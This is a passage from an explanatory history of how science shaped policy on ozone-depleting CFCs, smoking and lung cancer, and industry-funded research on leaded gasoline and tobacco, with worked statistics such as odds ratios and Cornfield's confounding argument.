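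The CFC explanation had a gap of its own. The reactions that Molina and Rowland described could not destroy so much ozone at that height, where most of the chlorine should have been locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In 1986 Susan Solomon of NOAA and her colleagues, Rowland among them, proposed that icy clouds release it. These clouds form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter stratosphere, and on the surface of their particles the two compounds react with each other:

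HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles and the chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes. In spring, sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. This explained why the hole appeared over Antarctica, where winds trap very cold air, and in spring, when sunlight returns while that air is still cold. The 1974 paper had set aside these reactions on particles as unknown.

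In August and September 1987, NASA led an expedition to test the explanations, each of which implied something different about the air inside the hole. NASA sent a DC-8 airliner fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane into the region, and combined their measurements with balloon and satellite data.

| Explanation | What the air in the hole should contain | What the aircraft found |
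|---|---|---|
| Chlorine from CFCs | A great deal of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone | A great deal of it |
| Air rising from below | More of the gases that are common in the lower atmosphere | Less of them, because the air had been sinking |
| Solar cycle | Extra nitrogen oxides, produced high up by an active sun | Unusually little of them |

The strongest evidence came from repeated flights across the edge of the hole, which showed that ozone loss followed high chlorine monoxide in the same air. In late August, chlorine monoxide was already high inside the hole, but ozone had hardly fallen. By mid-September, ozone dropped steeply at the same places along the flight path where chlorine monoxide rose. Schmidt considers the expedition's results definitive.

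The scientists announced their first findings about two weeks after the signing in Montreal, too late to affect the treaty's terms. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of experts, reported its reassessment of existing measurements from the ground and the air. It found that ozone had also declined by a small but significant amount over the heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. The panel attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and halons.

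When the talks opened in 1986, negotiators believed that 30 years of measurements showed no meaningful ozone loss in the middle latitudes. The panel later found a loss in the north by analyzing much the same records, over much the same years, more carefully. Correcting the data made the loss detectable without waiting for the damage to grow.

The findings showed that a 50 percent cut would not be enough. Scientists calculated that if chlorine and bromine stayed at their existing levels, the Antarctic hole would be permanent. For the ozone to recover, chlorine would have to fall from about three parts per billion to two, roughly its level in the early 1970s. DuPont announced its phase-out of CFCs in the same month as the panel's report. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production in industrialized countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward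 to the end of 1995.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could act quickly because the treaty lets them tighten its rules without negotiating a new one. Standing panels of experts review the science, technology and economics for them. The members also set up a fund to help poorer countries, many of which had seen ozone loss as a problem for rich countries to solve. Over time, the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90.

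### Checking whether the treaty works

Governments report their own production of CFCs to the treaty's secretariat, so a factory that hides its output from its government, or a government that looks away, will not show up in the figures. The gas will still show up in the air. Scientists can estimate a year's emissions (E) from the total amount in the atmosphere (B), its change over the year (ΔB) and the gas's average lifetime in years (τ):

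E = ΔB + B/τ

If a gas lasts 50 years in the air, the amount there should shrink by about 2 percent a year once emissions stop. If it shrinks by only 1 percent, annual emissions must equal about 1 percent of the amount in the air. Some emissions are legitimate, because old refrigerators and insulating foam leak for decades, but those leaks should decline.

In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen although countries were reporting almost no production, and the most likely explanation was that someone was making it illegally. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. By 2019 emissions had dropped sharply, after wide publicity and a series of Chinese inspections. The treaty's scientific panel considered the episode serious enough to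 review separately, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021).

Here a measurement led to a remedy within about a year. CFC-11 was already banned, so scientists only had to show that someone was breaking the ban, and roughly where. Nobody had to negotiate a new rule or prove again that CFC-11 was harmful.

Emissions of feedstocks, the exempt chemicals that factories use up in making others, have been harder to stop. In the 1990s the treaty's technical experts estimated that well-designed, well-managed plants let only about 0.5 percent of these chemicals escape. They also expected feedstock use to decline, because carbon tetrachloride, one of the main feedstocks, was used to make the CFCs that governments were phasing out.

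Reimann and colleagues show that both assumptions were wrong. Reported feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, partly because manufacturers need ozone-depleting chemicals to make newer refrigerants and a plastic for electric car batteries. About 3.6 percent of feedstock now typically leaks. This figure is the sum of estimated losses during production (2.5 percent), transport (0.5 percent) and use (0.6 percent), and it falls within the 2 to 4 percent that other scientists had derived from atmospheric measurements. Ignoring changes in the mix of chemicals, emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would have been if feedstock use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 percent had leaked.

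The original figure was an estimate for good factories, but governments applied it to all factories. The first clear sign of trouble was that carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, when the ban on its other uses took full effect. This was more than the known sources could explain.

Reimann and colleagues calculate that if feedstock leakage continues at the present rate, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073. At 0.5 percent leakage they would do so in 2066, so the delay from feedstocks is about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) prints the 2073 date near another forecast, from WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, that ozone outside the polar regions will recover by around 2040. The 33 years between those dates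 are not a measure of the delay, because the 2040 date is for ozone itself, which also depends on temperature and on other gases, while the 2073 date is for the chemicals that destroy it.

The executive summary of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion (2022)* had already listed the rapid growth of feedstock use and emissions as a concern. The experts who advise the treaty produce an assessment every four years. The summary of the next one is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

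The ozone hole is a poor year-to-year guide to the treaty's success. It was small in 2025 and large in 2026. A hole's apparent severity also depends on what is measured. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles on September 18, about 90 percent of the record area set in 2000, but NOAA found that ozone loss within it was less severe than in the record-breaking holes of 10 or 20 years ago. The hole has also been forming later in the season in recent years, which NASA's Paul Newman takes as a sign of healing. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica is a better test of the treaty because the weather affects it much less. According to the WMO, that amount has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared.

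All these checks depend on instruments that need continued funding. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a September 2026 warning from WMO that the network of ground stations tracking the ozone layer is shrinking. Satellites cannot fully replace the stations, because their instruments differ and scientists need ground readings to compare them. The stations that sample the air for banned gases are also unevenly spread. Scientists could locate the CFC-11 emissions because stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind, and large parts of the world have no station in a similar position.

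In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Kigali and discussed building new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they acknowledged the gaps were important but could not agree on issues such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. The same meeting agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries carry out the treaty.

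## Population studies of smoking and lung cancer

Scientists could test the cause of the ozone hole by flying into it, but they had to compare large groups of people to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer, because the disease also kills some people who have never smoked.

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, but deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Others blamed car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, or cigarettes. All of these had become more common over the same decades, so no one could tell from the trend alone which was responsible.

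### Comparing patients with and without cancer

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll and Bradford Hill used a case-control design, in which researchers start with people who have a disease (the cases), find similar people who do not (the controls), and ask both groups about their past. This is quick because researchers do not have to wait for the disease to develop.

Twenty London hospitals notified Doll, a physician, and Hill, a statistician, when they admitted patients with lung cancer. Hospital social workers interviewed each patient, then interviewed someone without cancer of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. A smoker was anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The results for men were:

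| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Controls | 622 | 27 |

The odds that a patient had smoked were 647 to 2, and the odds for a control were 622 to 27. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

(647 / 2) ÷ (622 / 27) ≈ 14

This figure compares how common smoking was among people with and without lung cancer. A smoker would rather know how common the disease is among smokers and non-smokers, but the arithmetic gives the same answer, because (647 / 622) ÷ (2 / 27) is also about 14. When a disease is rare, the odds of getting it are almost the same as the risk, so the figure suggests that smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer.

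The odds ratio does not give a smoker's actual chance of getting lung cancer, because half the men in the table had the disease only as a result of the researchers choosing one control for each patient. It is also imprecise, because only two of the patients were non-smokers. With four, it would have been about 7. A standard calculation from the actual data gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 59. Since nearly every man had smoked, the amount smoked was more informative. Among the male smokers, 26 percent of the patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the controls.

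The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they might have exaggerated those patients' smoking. Diagnostic mistakes made it possible to check for this bias. The interviewers wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer, yet the smoking habits they recorded for them were much like those of the other patients without the disease. Biased interviewers would have recorded these patients as heavier smokers.

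Doll and Hill found that lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than controls to say they inhaled (62 percent against 67 percent), although inhaled smoke ought to do more harm. The difference disappeared when they compared the patients with everyone else they had interviewed, but they still could not explain why inhaling seemed not to affect the risk.

Using hospital patients as controls probably made the link look weaker than it was, because some of them were probably in the hospital with other diseases that smoking causes.

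The Americans Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar study of 605 men with lung cancer a few months earlier. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, judged smoking the most likely of the suspected causes. In Germany, F. H. Müller had already found in 1939 that 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists seldom cited the German studies until much later, partly because of the war.

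### Following healthy people

Mendes points out in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement* that people with lung cancer may overstate how much they smoked, and people without it may understate it. A cohort study avoids this problem because researchers record people's habits while they are healthy, then track who dies of what. Such a study has to be very large, because few people in any group will die of lung cancer within a few years.

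In October 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to British doctors, and about 34,440 men replied, 69 percent of the male doctors then alive. Whenever a death certificate mentioned lung cancer, the researchers checked the diagnosis, and they referred doubtful cases to a chest specialist who did not know whether the man had smoked (Doll and Peto 1976, *Mortality in relation to smoking*).

In January 1952 E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society began a larger study. They had 22,000 volunteers recruit about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 and report which had died. The first results from the study of British doctors came out in June 1954. That August, after about 20 months of follow-up, Hammond and Horn wrote that in their opinion the links between regular cigarette smoking and deaths from lung cancer and coronary disease reflected cause and effect.

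In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), US Surgeon General Leroy Burney reviewed the early death rates from both studies. After 44 months, American men who had smoked only cigarettes were dying of lung cancer at a rate of 127 per 100,000 a year, compared with 13 for men who had never smoked. The table shows his figures for the British doctors, followed by those from *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005).

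| Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Non-smokers | Light smokers | Moderate smokers | Heavy smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British doctors, first four and a half years | 7 | 47 | 86 | 166 |
| British doctors, all 50 years | 17 | 131 | 234 | 415 |

The rates are higher in the second row mainly because the doctors had grown older. The ratio of the heavy smokers' rate to the non-smokers' rate hardly changed, from 24 in the first row to 25 in the second.

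Lung cancer accounted for only 13.5 percent of the extra deaths among smokers in the American study, while coronary disease accounted for 52 percent (Hammond, 1958). Researchers noticed the lung cancer first because so few non-smokers die of it. Heart disease is common in non-smokers too, so its larger number of extra deaths among smokers was harder to see.

### Could an inherited trait explain the link?

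R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a leading geneticist, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* titled *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he objected to calls for a publicity campaign, which he thought might alarm people about "possibly an entirely imaginary cause."

Fisher suspected a confounder, a third factor linked to both the supposed cause and the harm. He proposed that an inherited trait might make people want to smoke and also make them prone to lung cancer. In that case, smokers would get lung cancer more often even if cigarettes were harmless, and quitting would not lower their risk. He cited a study of the smoking habits of identical and fraternal twins as evidence that genes influence smoking.

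The objection was reasonable. The surest way to rule out a trait that causes both smoking and lung cancer is to randomly assign people to smoke or not, and nobody could keep such an experiment going for 30 years. In 1950 Doll and Hill had written only that they could not imagine a common cause.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, replied that the excess risk among smokers was too large for such an explanation. Their argument shows how common the trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a trait X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have X, then the risk for smokers divided by the risk for non-smokers is:

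[1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

If smokers got lung cancer more often only because some other cause, X, was more common among them, the ratio of their risk to that of non-smokers could not exceed the ratio of X's prevalence in the two groups. Nor could it exceed the factor by which X raised the risk of lung cancer. The studies had found that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain that, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and would have to raise the risk at least ninefold.

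If 10 percent of non-smokers had X, at least 90 percent of smokers would need to have it, and that would be enough only if nobody without X ever got lung cancer. More realistically, if X raised the risk twentyfold and 5 percent of non-smokers had it, 87 percent of smokers would need to have it, 17 times the share among non-smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers had this weaker X, the explanation would fail even if every smoker had it.

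Heavy smokers had a relative risk of lung cancer of about 60, as Zwahlen, of the University of Bern, notes in a commentary on the paper. A trait that explained all of the excess would have to be at least 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found one that came close. Such a trait could still exist, and a weaker one could explain a small part of the excess.

Fisher's theory had other problems. Genes do not change fast enough to multiply a country's lung cancer deaths by 15 in 25 years. People who quit smoking also had a lower risk the longer they stayed off cigarettes. If the difference were in their genes, their risk should have been low from the start. Between 1951 and 1971 the British doctors cut their smoking from an average of 9.1 cigarettes a day to 3.6. Doll and Peto found that lung cancer became relatively less common among them over that period,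 while other cancers did not.

The statistician Joseph Berkson found it suspicious that smoking was linked to so many unrelated diseases, and suggested that non-smokers might simply be hardier people. If so, smokers should also have died more often of cancers that other research had not clearly tied to smoking. But in the British doctors' later records, Doll and colleagues found that the death rates for a group of 13 such cancers were 66 per 100,000 among lifelong non-smokers and 63 among current cigarette smokers.

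### Mouse experiments and Hill's nine considerations

Many doctors were not used to treating statistics as proof. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the period, this was why Ernest Kennaway's earlier work linking cigarettes to lung cancer had carried little weight in Britain.

Laboratory experiments made it more plausible that smoke could cause cancer. In 1953 Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice over long periods produced tumors, some of them cancerous. Other laboratories confirmed this, and chemists found that cigarette smoke contained benzpyrene, a cancer-causing chemical also present in soot. But painting tar on a mouse's back is very different from inhaling smoke, and one researcher spent five years exposing mice, rats and hamsters to strong smoke without producing a single lung tumor. Burney called the animal evidence inconclusive,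 and the scientific spokesman for the tobacco industry's research committee cited the failed inhalation experiments as a reason for doubt.

Autopsies provided some of the missing evidence. Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues examined about 25,000 sections of airway tissue from 117 people. They found the fewest abnormal cells in non-smokers, more in light smokers, more again in heavy smokers, and the most in people who had died of lung cancer.

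In 1965 Hill set out nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal:

- how strong it is
- whether different studies agree
- whether the exposure is linked to one specific disease
- whether the exposure comes first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether there is a plausible biological mechanism
- whether it fits with other known facts
- whether there is experimental support
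- whether similar exposures have similar effects

Hill did not mean his nine viewpoints as a checklist that a cause must pass. Smoking does well on most of them but badly on specificity, as Berkson had complained. Its link to many diseases is less damaging to the case than it sounds, because smoke contains thousands of chemicals, which the blood carries to many organs. Schield, who writes on statistical literacy, notes that Hill put strength of association first, and considers Cornfield's argument about strength critical to the case against smoking.

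### Official reports and the first laws

Health officials said that smoking caused lung cancer well before governments did much about it. Britain's Medical Research Council concluded in 1957 that the most reasonable interpretation of the relationship was direct cause and effect. In 1959 US Surgeon General Leroy Burney named smoking as the main cause of the increase in lung cancer, but the only remedy he offered smokers was to stop.

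The Royal College of Physicians in London went further in 1962, recommending higher taxes on cigarettes and restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places. In the United States, the American Cancer Society and two other health organizations asked President Kennedy in June 1961 for a national commission. Kennedy passed the request to his Surgeon General, Luther Terry, who set up an expert committee. In 1963 a *New York Times* editorial advised people to wait for the Surgeon General's report before making up their minds, according to Visionlearning's *Comparison in practice*.

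Terry's committee, which reported in January 1964, drew on seven large cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men. On average, smokers in these studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* records that the ratio varied from 4.9 to 20.2 between studies. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths among the company's heavy-smoking workforce. Those studies compared employees with the general public, which includes people too ill to work.

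The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that it was a serious enough hazard "to warrant appropriate remedial action," but did not specify the action. On lung cancer, the report mainly confirmed what Burney had said in 1959, but it drew on more data and received much more publicity.

The first laws were mild. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965. The US Federal Trade Commission had planned to require a warning about death and cancer on packs and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a law requiring a milder warning on packs from 1966, which said that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." The law also barred the commission for several years from requiring any warning in advertisements.

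In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, effective January 1971. As a side effect, the ban ended most of the anti-smoking messages that stations running cigarette advertisements had been required to broadcast since 1967.

Governments had taxed tobacco for revenue long before they worried about lung cancer. When Britain sharply raised the duty in 1947, many people cut down a great deal, but Doll and Hill noted that they often returned to their old level, or nearly so, within months. Taxes became one of the main tools of tobacco control, but a single increase was not enough to keep people smoking less.

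### Second-hand smoke and indoor bans

In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of 91,540 non-smoking wives whom he had followed for 14 years. The wives of heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of the wives of non-smokers, and the risk rose with the amount the husband smoked. The results suggested that smoking also harmed non-smokers, which weakened the argument by opponents of restrictions that adults should be free to take the risk.

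By Cornfield's test, this was much weaker evidence than the studies of smokers. A confounder would need to be only twice as common among the wives of heavy smokers to explain a doubled risk. Some of the wives might also have smoked in secret, and because smokers tend to marry smokers, a few such women could create a false link.

Later studies in various countries generally found a smaller effect, with a 20 to 30 percent higher risk for non-smokers who lived with a smoker. An effect this small could not establish causation by itself, so the case relied more on Hill's other considerations. The studies broadly agreed, and non-smokers breathed many of the same cancer-causing chemicals as smokers. Since light smokers had a higher risk than non-smokers, it was reasonable to expect some risk at still lower doses. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer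 in healthy non-smokers.

This evidence, though weaker, helped produce some of the strongest laws. Congress banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights by 1990. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs. The bans protected bar staff and cabin crew, who had not chosen to smoke, and made it harder for smokers to keep smoking.

Indoor bans had other reasons behind them besides the studies. Minnesota required non-smoking areas in many public places in 1975, six years before Hirayama's paper, and many people disliked the smell. But a bad smell would justify separate seating more easily than a complete ban. The health evidence probably mattered most in extending the laws to bars and restaurants, whose owners often opposed them.

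### How slowly smoking declined

Americans smoked an average of 54 cigarettes each in 1900. The average peaked at 4,345 in 1963, according to Mendes, 13 years after the major studies of 1950.

In 1965, 42.4 percent of American adults smoked, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). The newest figure, for 2025, is 9.1 percent, according to *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). The rate took about 40 years to halve and roughly another 20 to halve again. In percentage points, though, the long-run decline was fairly steady, at a little over half a point a year.

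In Britain, 80 percent of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30 percent did by 2005, as Kinlen (2005) notes in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. Among all adults in the United Kingdom, the rate fell from 20.2 percent in 2011 to 9.8 percent, or about 4.9 million people, in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*, released in October 2026.

Deaths took even longer to fall. Lung cancer death rates among American men peaked in 1990, 27 years after cigarette consumption did. Women took up smoking in large numbers about two decades after men, and their death rate did not start to fall until 2003.

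Fortune (2026) attributes the American decline in smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes. Because these overlapped for decades, national smoking rates cannot show how much each contributed. All of them except the price rises depended heavily on the evidence that smoking kills. Without the population studies, the decline would probably have come much later.

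### Why strong evidence had so little early effect

The British doctors responded to the evidence much faster than other people. Doll and Peto found that the doctors smoked 88 percent as many cigarettes as other British men of the same ages in 1951, but only 37 percent as many by 1971. No law required them to cut down. They were better placed than most people to understand the research, and many had seen patients die of lung cancer. They still smoked an average of 3.6 cigarettes a day two decades after the first major studies.

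Addiction is one reason, because a warning label works best for people who can easily act on it, and many smokers want to stop but cannot. The 1964 committee described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not officially call nicotine addictive until 1988. The early remedies mostly gave people information and left them to decide.

The long delay before disease also made the danger easy to ignore, even though smokers had the most to gain by stopping when they were young and least likely to feel ill. According to Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004), smokers lose about ten years of life on average, but stopping at 30 avoids nearly all of that loss, while stopping at 60 gains only about three years.

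Unlike the makers of spray cans, smokers had no easy substitute, because nothing harmless gave them nicotine the way cigarettes did. Many switched to filter-tipped cigarettes, whose share of the American market grew from 1.4 percent in 1952 to about half by 1959. But Burney warned that nobody had shown that filters materially reduced the hazard.

Electronic cigarettes are a closer substitute for cigarettes. They expose users to fewer toxic chemicals than smoking does, but they are not harmless, and most contain nicotine. Arrazola, Husten and colleagues reported in *Notes from the Field* that between 2017 and 2023 the number of American adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only electronic cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million. Those totals do not show how many people switched, since some of the new users had never smoked.

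Cigarettes were also very profitable, and tobacco taxes brought governments substantial revenue. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell other chemicals to many of the same customers, but a cigarette company that accepted the evidence would have been telling its customers to stop buying its main product. The cigarette companies instead disputed the evidence and funded their own research.

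## Research paid for by lead and tobacco companies

The makers of leaded gasoline responded to a health scare with their own research in the 1920s, before the cigarette companies did the same, and their studies dominated the subject for about 40 years. In both industries, company-funded research helped delay a remedy. The lead industry's chief scientist seems to have believed his mistaken conclusions, whereas the cigarette companies publicly raised doubts that some of their own staff did not share.

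### A government study with a company veto

Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. A few weeks earlier, its inventor, Thomas Midgley of General Motors, had admitted to the Surgeon General that nobody had collected experimental data on its health effects. But he expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect, according to *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's 1985 history based on government archives.

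General Motors realized that people would distrust its own study, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The company's control over the results grew with each contract. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism." That August the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive, had "approval" added to these terms, which gave it a veto. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case one leaked to the newspapers.

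In late October, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and made 35 others severely ill. The day after the fifth death, the bureau released its preliminary findings that exhaust from leaded gasoline posed little danger to the public. The companies wanted to keep the danger to workers separate from the danger to the public, because they could promise to make the factories safer but might have to stop selling the product if exhaust was dangerous.

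Scientists attacked the bureau's report. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected to its funding and to experimental conditions that he thought made it impossible to answer the question. He later pointed out that after some months of exposure to exhaust, the dust in the bureau's test chamber was 10 percent lead. He expected dust in garages to reach a similar lead content.

### The conference of 1925

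The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records a promise by Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before. He said the company would immediately stop distributing leaded gasoline if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists," but that nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinions.

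A New York hospital director who had treated survivors of the October poisonings proposed the opposite rule, that companies should withhold leaded gasoline until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, asked chemists to find a substitute. She recalled that in 1917, during the war, Britain had replaced a toxic varnish solvent on its fighter planes after 12 deaths. Henderson's colleagues at Yale thought other substances could stop engine knock. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes the industry's claim that it had no alternative as false.

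The conference settled on a committee of seven experts and a study paid for entirely with public money. The companies therefore did not fund the study that found "no good grounds" for a ban.

### What the committee's study could show

The study was careful in some ways. Doctors identified the men by number, and the examiners did not know who had worked with leaded gasoline. They measured lead in the men's feces and looked for stippled red blood cells, whose dark specks can be a sign of lead absorption.

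| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 | 35 percent |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 34 percent |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | 21 | 47 percent |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | 57 | 71 percent |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 98 percent |

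The drivers seemed unaffected. The garage workers who handled leaded gasoline had absorbed more lead than those who did not, and the blood tests were consistent with this, but none of them had clear symptoms of poisoning.

The study included only 134 men who worked with leaded gasoline, so its results were weak evidence of safety. Even if 2.2 percent of such men developed lead poisoning within two years, there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.978¹³⁴) of finding no cases among 134. If 1 percent did, the chance would be about 26 percent. The study also excluded children, lasted only about two years, and covered only illnesses that doctors already recognized.

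Howell, Chesley and colleagues acknowledged most of this in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) and wanted Congress to pay for further research. But Nriagu points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (1998) that newspapers and others widely reported the result as showing that leaded gasoline was safe. Sales resumed in June 1926. The Public Health Service declined to fund the further research and accepted Kehoe's view that it should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned."

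### Kehoe's argument

Over the following decades Kehoe built a case that the lead in most people's bodies was harmless. He found lead even in people who had never worked with it, and he began by treating it as something people had always taken in with their food and water.

Kehoe then fed lead to volunteers, or had them breathe it in a test chamber, and measured how much they excreted. He found that in most cases excretion eventually rose to match intake, so lead did not go on building up. A simple model shows why. If a person absorbs an amount I each day and excretes a fraction k of the amount in the body, B, then:

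dB/dt = I − kB

The amount in the body stops changing when B = I/k.

Kehoe's last step was to set a threshold. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that doctors had not found lead poisoning in young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or about 80 micrograms per deciliter. From the chamber experiments, he estimated that air containing 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter was safe to breathe. City air usually contained a small fraction of that, so he saw "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about the public.

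The balance experiments were probably right, but they do not show that anyone is safe. In the model, doubling the intake doubles the amount of lead at which the body settles, so a person can be in balance at a harmful level. The threshold was not much better evidence of safety, because Kehoe counted only illness that a doctor could diagnose as lead poisoning, which excluded any subtler damage at lower levels.

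The most serious flaw in Kehoe's research was that his comparison groups had also absorbed lead from industry, which made contamination look normal. Similarly, if everyone in a town smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, a doctor who compared people smoking ten with people smoking twelve might conclude that ten was a natural amount and caused no disease.

Kehoe had already encountered this problem in his laboratory. At the 1925 conference he explained that his control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed it from cans of concentrated fluid stored in the same room. He treated this as an accident with no bearing on ordinary conditions.

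Two scientists immediately disputed his view of normal lead. Frederick Flinn of Columbia, whose own research Ethyl was funding, said that most doctors would not expect to find lead in a normal person's feces or urine. Joseph Aub of Harvard had analyzed bones from 26 amputations. He detected no lead in ten and some in seven, mostly from people who turned out to have been exposed to it.

The government committee soon found small amounts of lead in ten Public Health Service laboratory workers who had no known exposure. Kehoe was right that lead was common in ordinary people, and his critics were partly wrong. Nobody could yet measure how much lead people had carried before industry began spreading it. Clair Patterson did not estimate this until 1965.

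### Why Kehoe's error lasted so long

Few independent scientists could check Kehoe's work. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for the one dollar a year he received from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safe levels of lead for workers and the public. *Round and Round It Goes* concludes that the industry dominated American lead research after the early 1920s.

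Doctors had also published dozens of articles on lead poisoning in children, and by 1934 nine countries and the Australian state of Queensland had banned or restricted lead paint. But most of the articles described children sick enough to be in the hospital, so they could not show how smaller amounts affected children who seemed well.

The dependence on industry money also affected attempts at independent review, because it is hard to find experts with no connection to an industry that has paid for most of the research on a subject. In the early 1970s the EPA commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Research Council. Several of its panel members and advisers had worked for, or received money from, the oil and lead-additive industries. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA did not base its health assessment on the report,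 while the lead industry used the report to reassure the public.

In 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* printed an unsigned editorial saying that reports from health officials supported the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline for the public. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, wrote it. He also passed a labor group's criticisms of the Bureau of Mines study to the government so officials could prepare a reply. Sixty years later, the journal discovered how it had come to print the editorial, according to Rosner (2026) in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead, but Hayhurst's own letters support the account, including one he signed as Ethyl's consultant.

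### The Frank Statement

In December 1953, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumors in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm of John W. Hill, who persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. The purpose of this support, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, was to amplify skeptics and create controversy.

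On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached about 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health," promised to put people's health above every other business consideration, and announced a joint research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

The Frank Statement mixed reasonable doubts with misleading ones. It said that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, which was fair in January 1954, because the first results from the large studies of healthy smokers came out only that summer. It also said that lung cancer had many possible causes, which was true but did not rule out cigarettes as one of them.

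The companies also claimed that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. This was a good objection to evidence from the national trend in lung cancer deaths, but a bad one to Doll and Hill's 1950 study, because their patients with and without the disease had mostly lived among the same cars and roads.

### What the companies funded and what they knew

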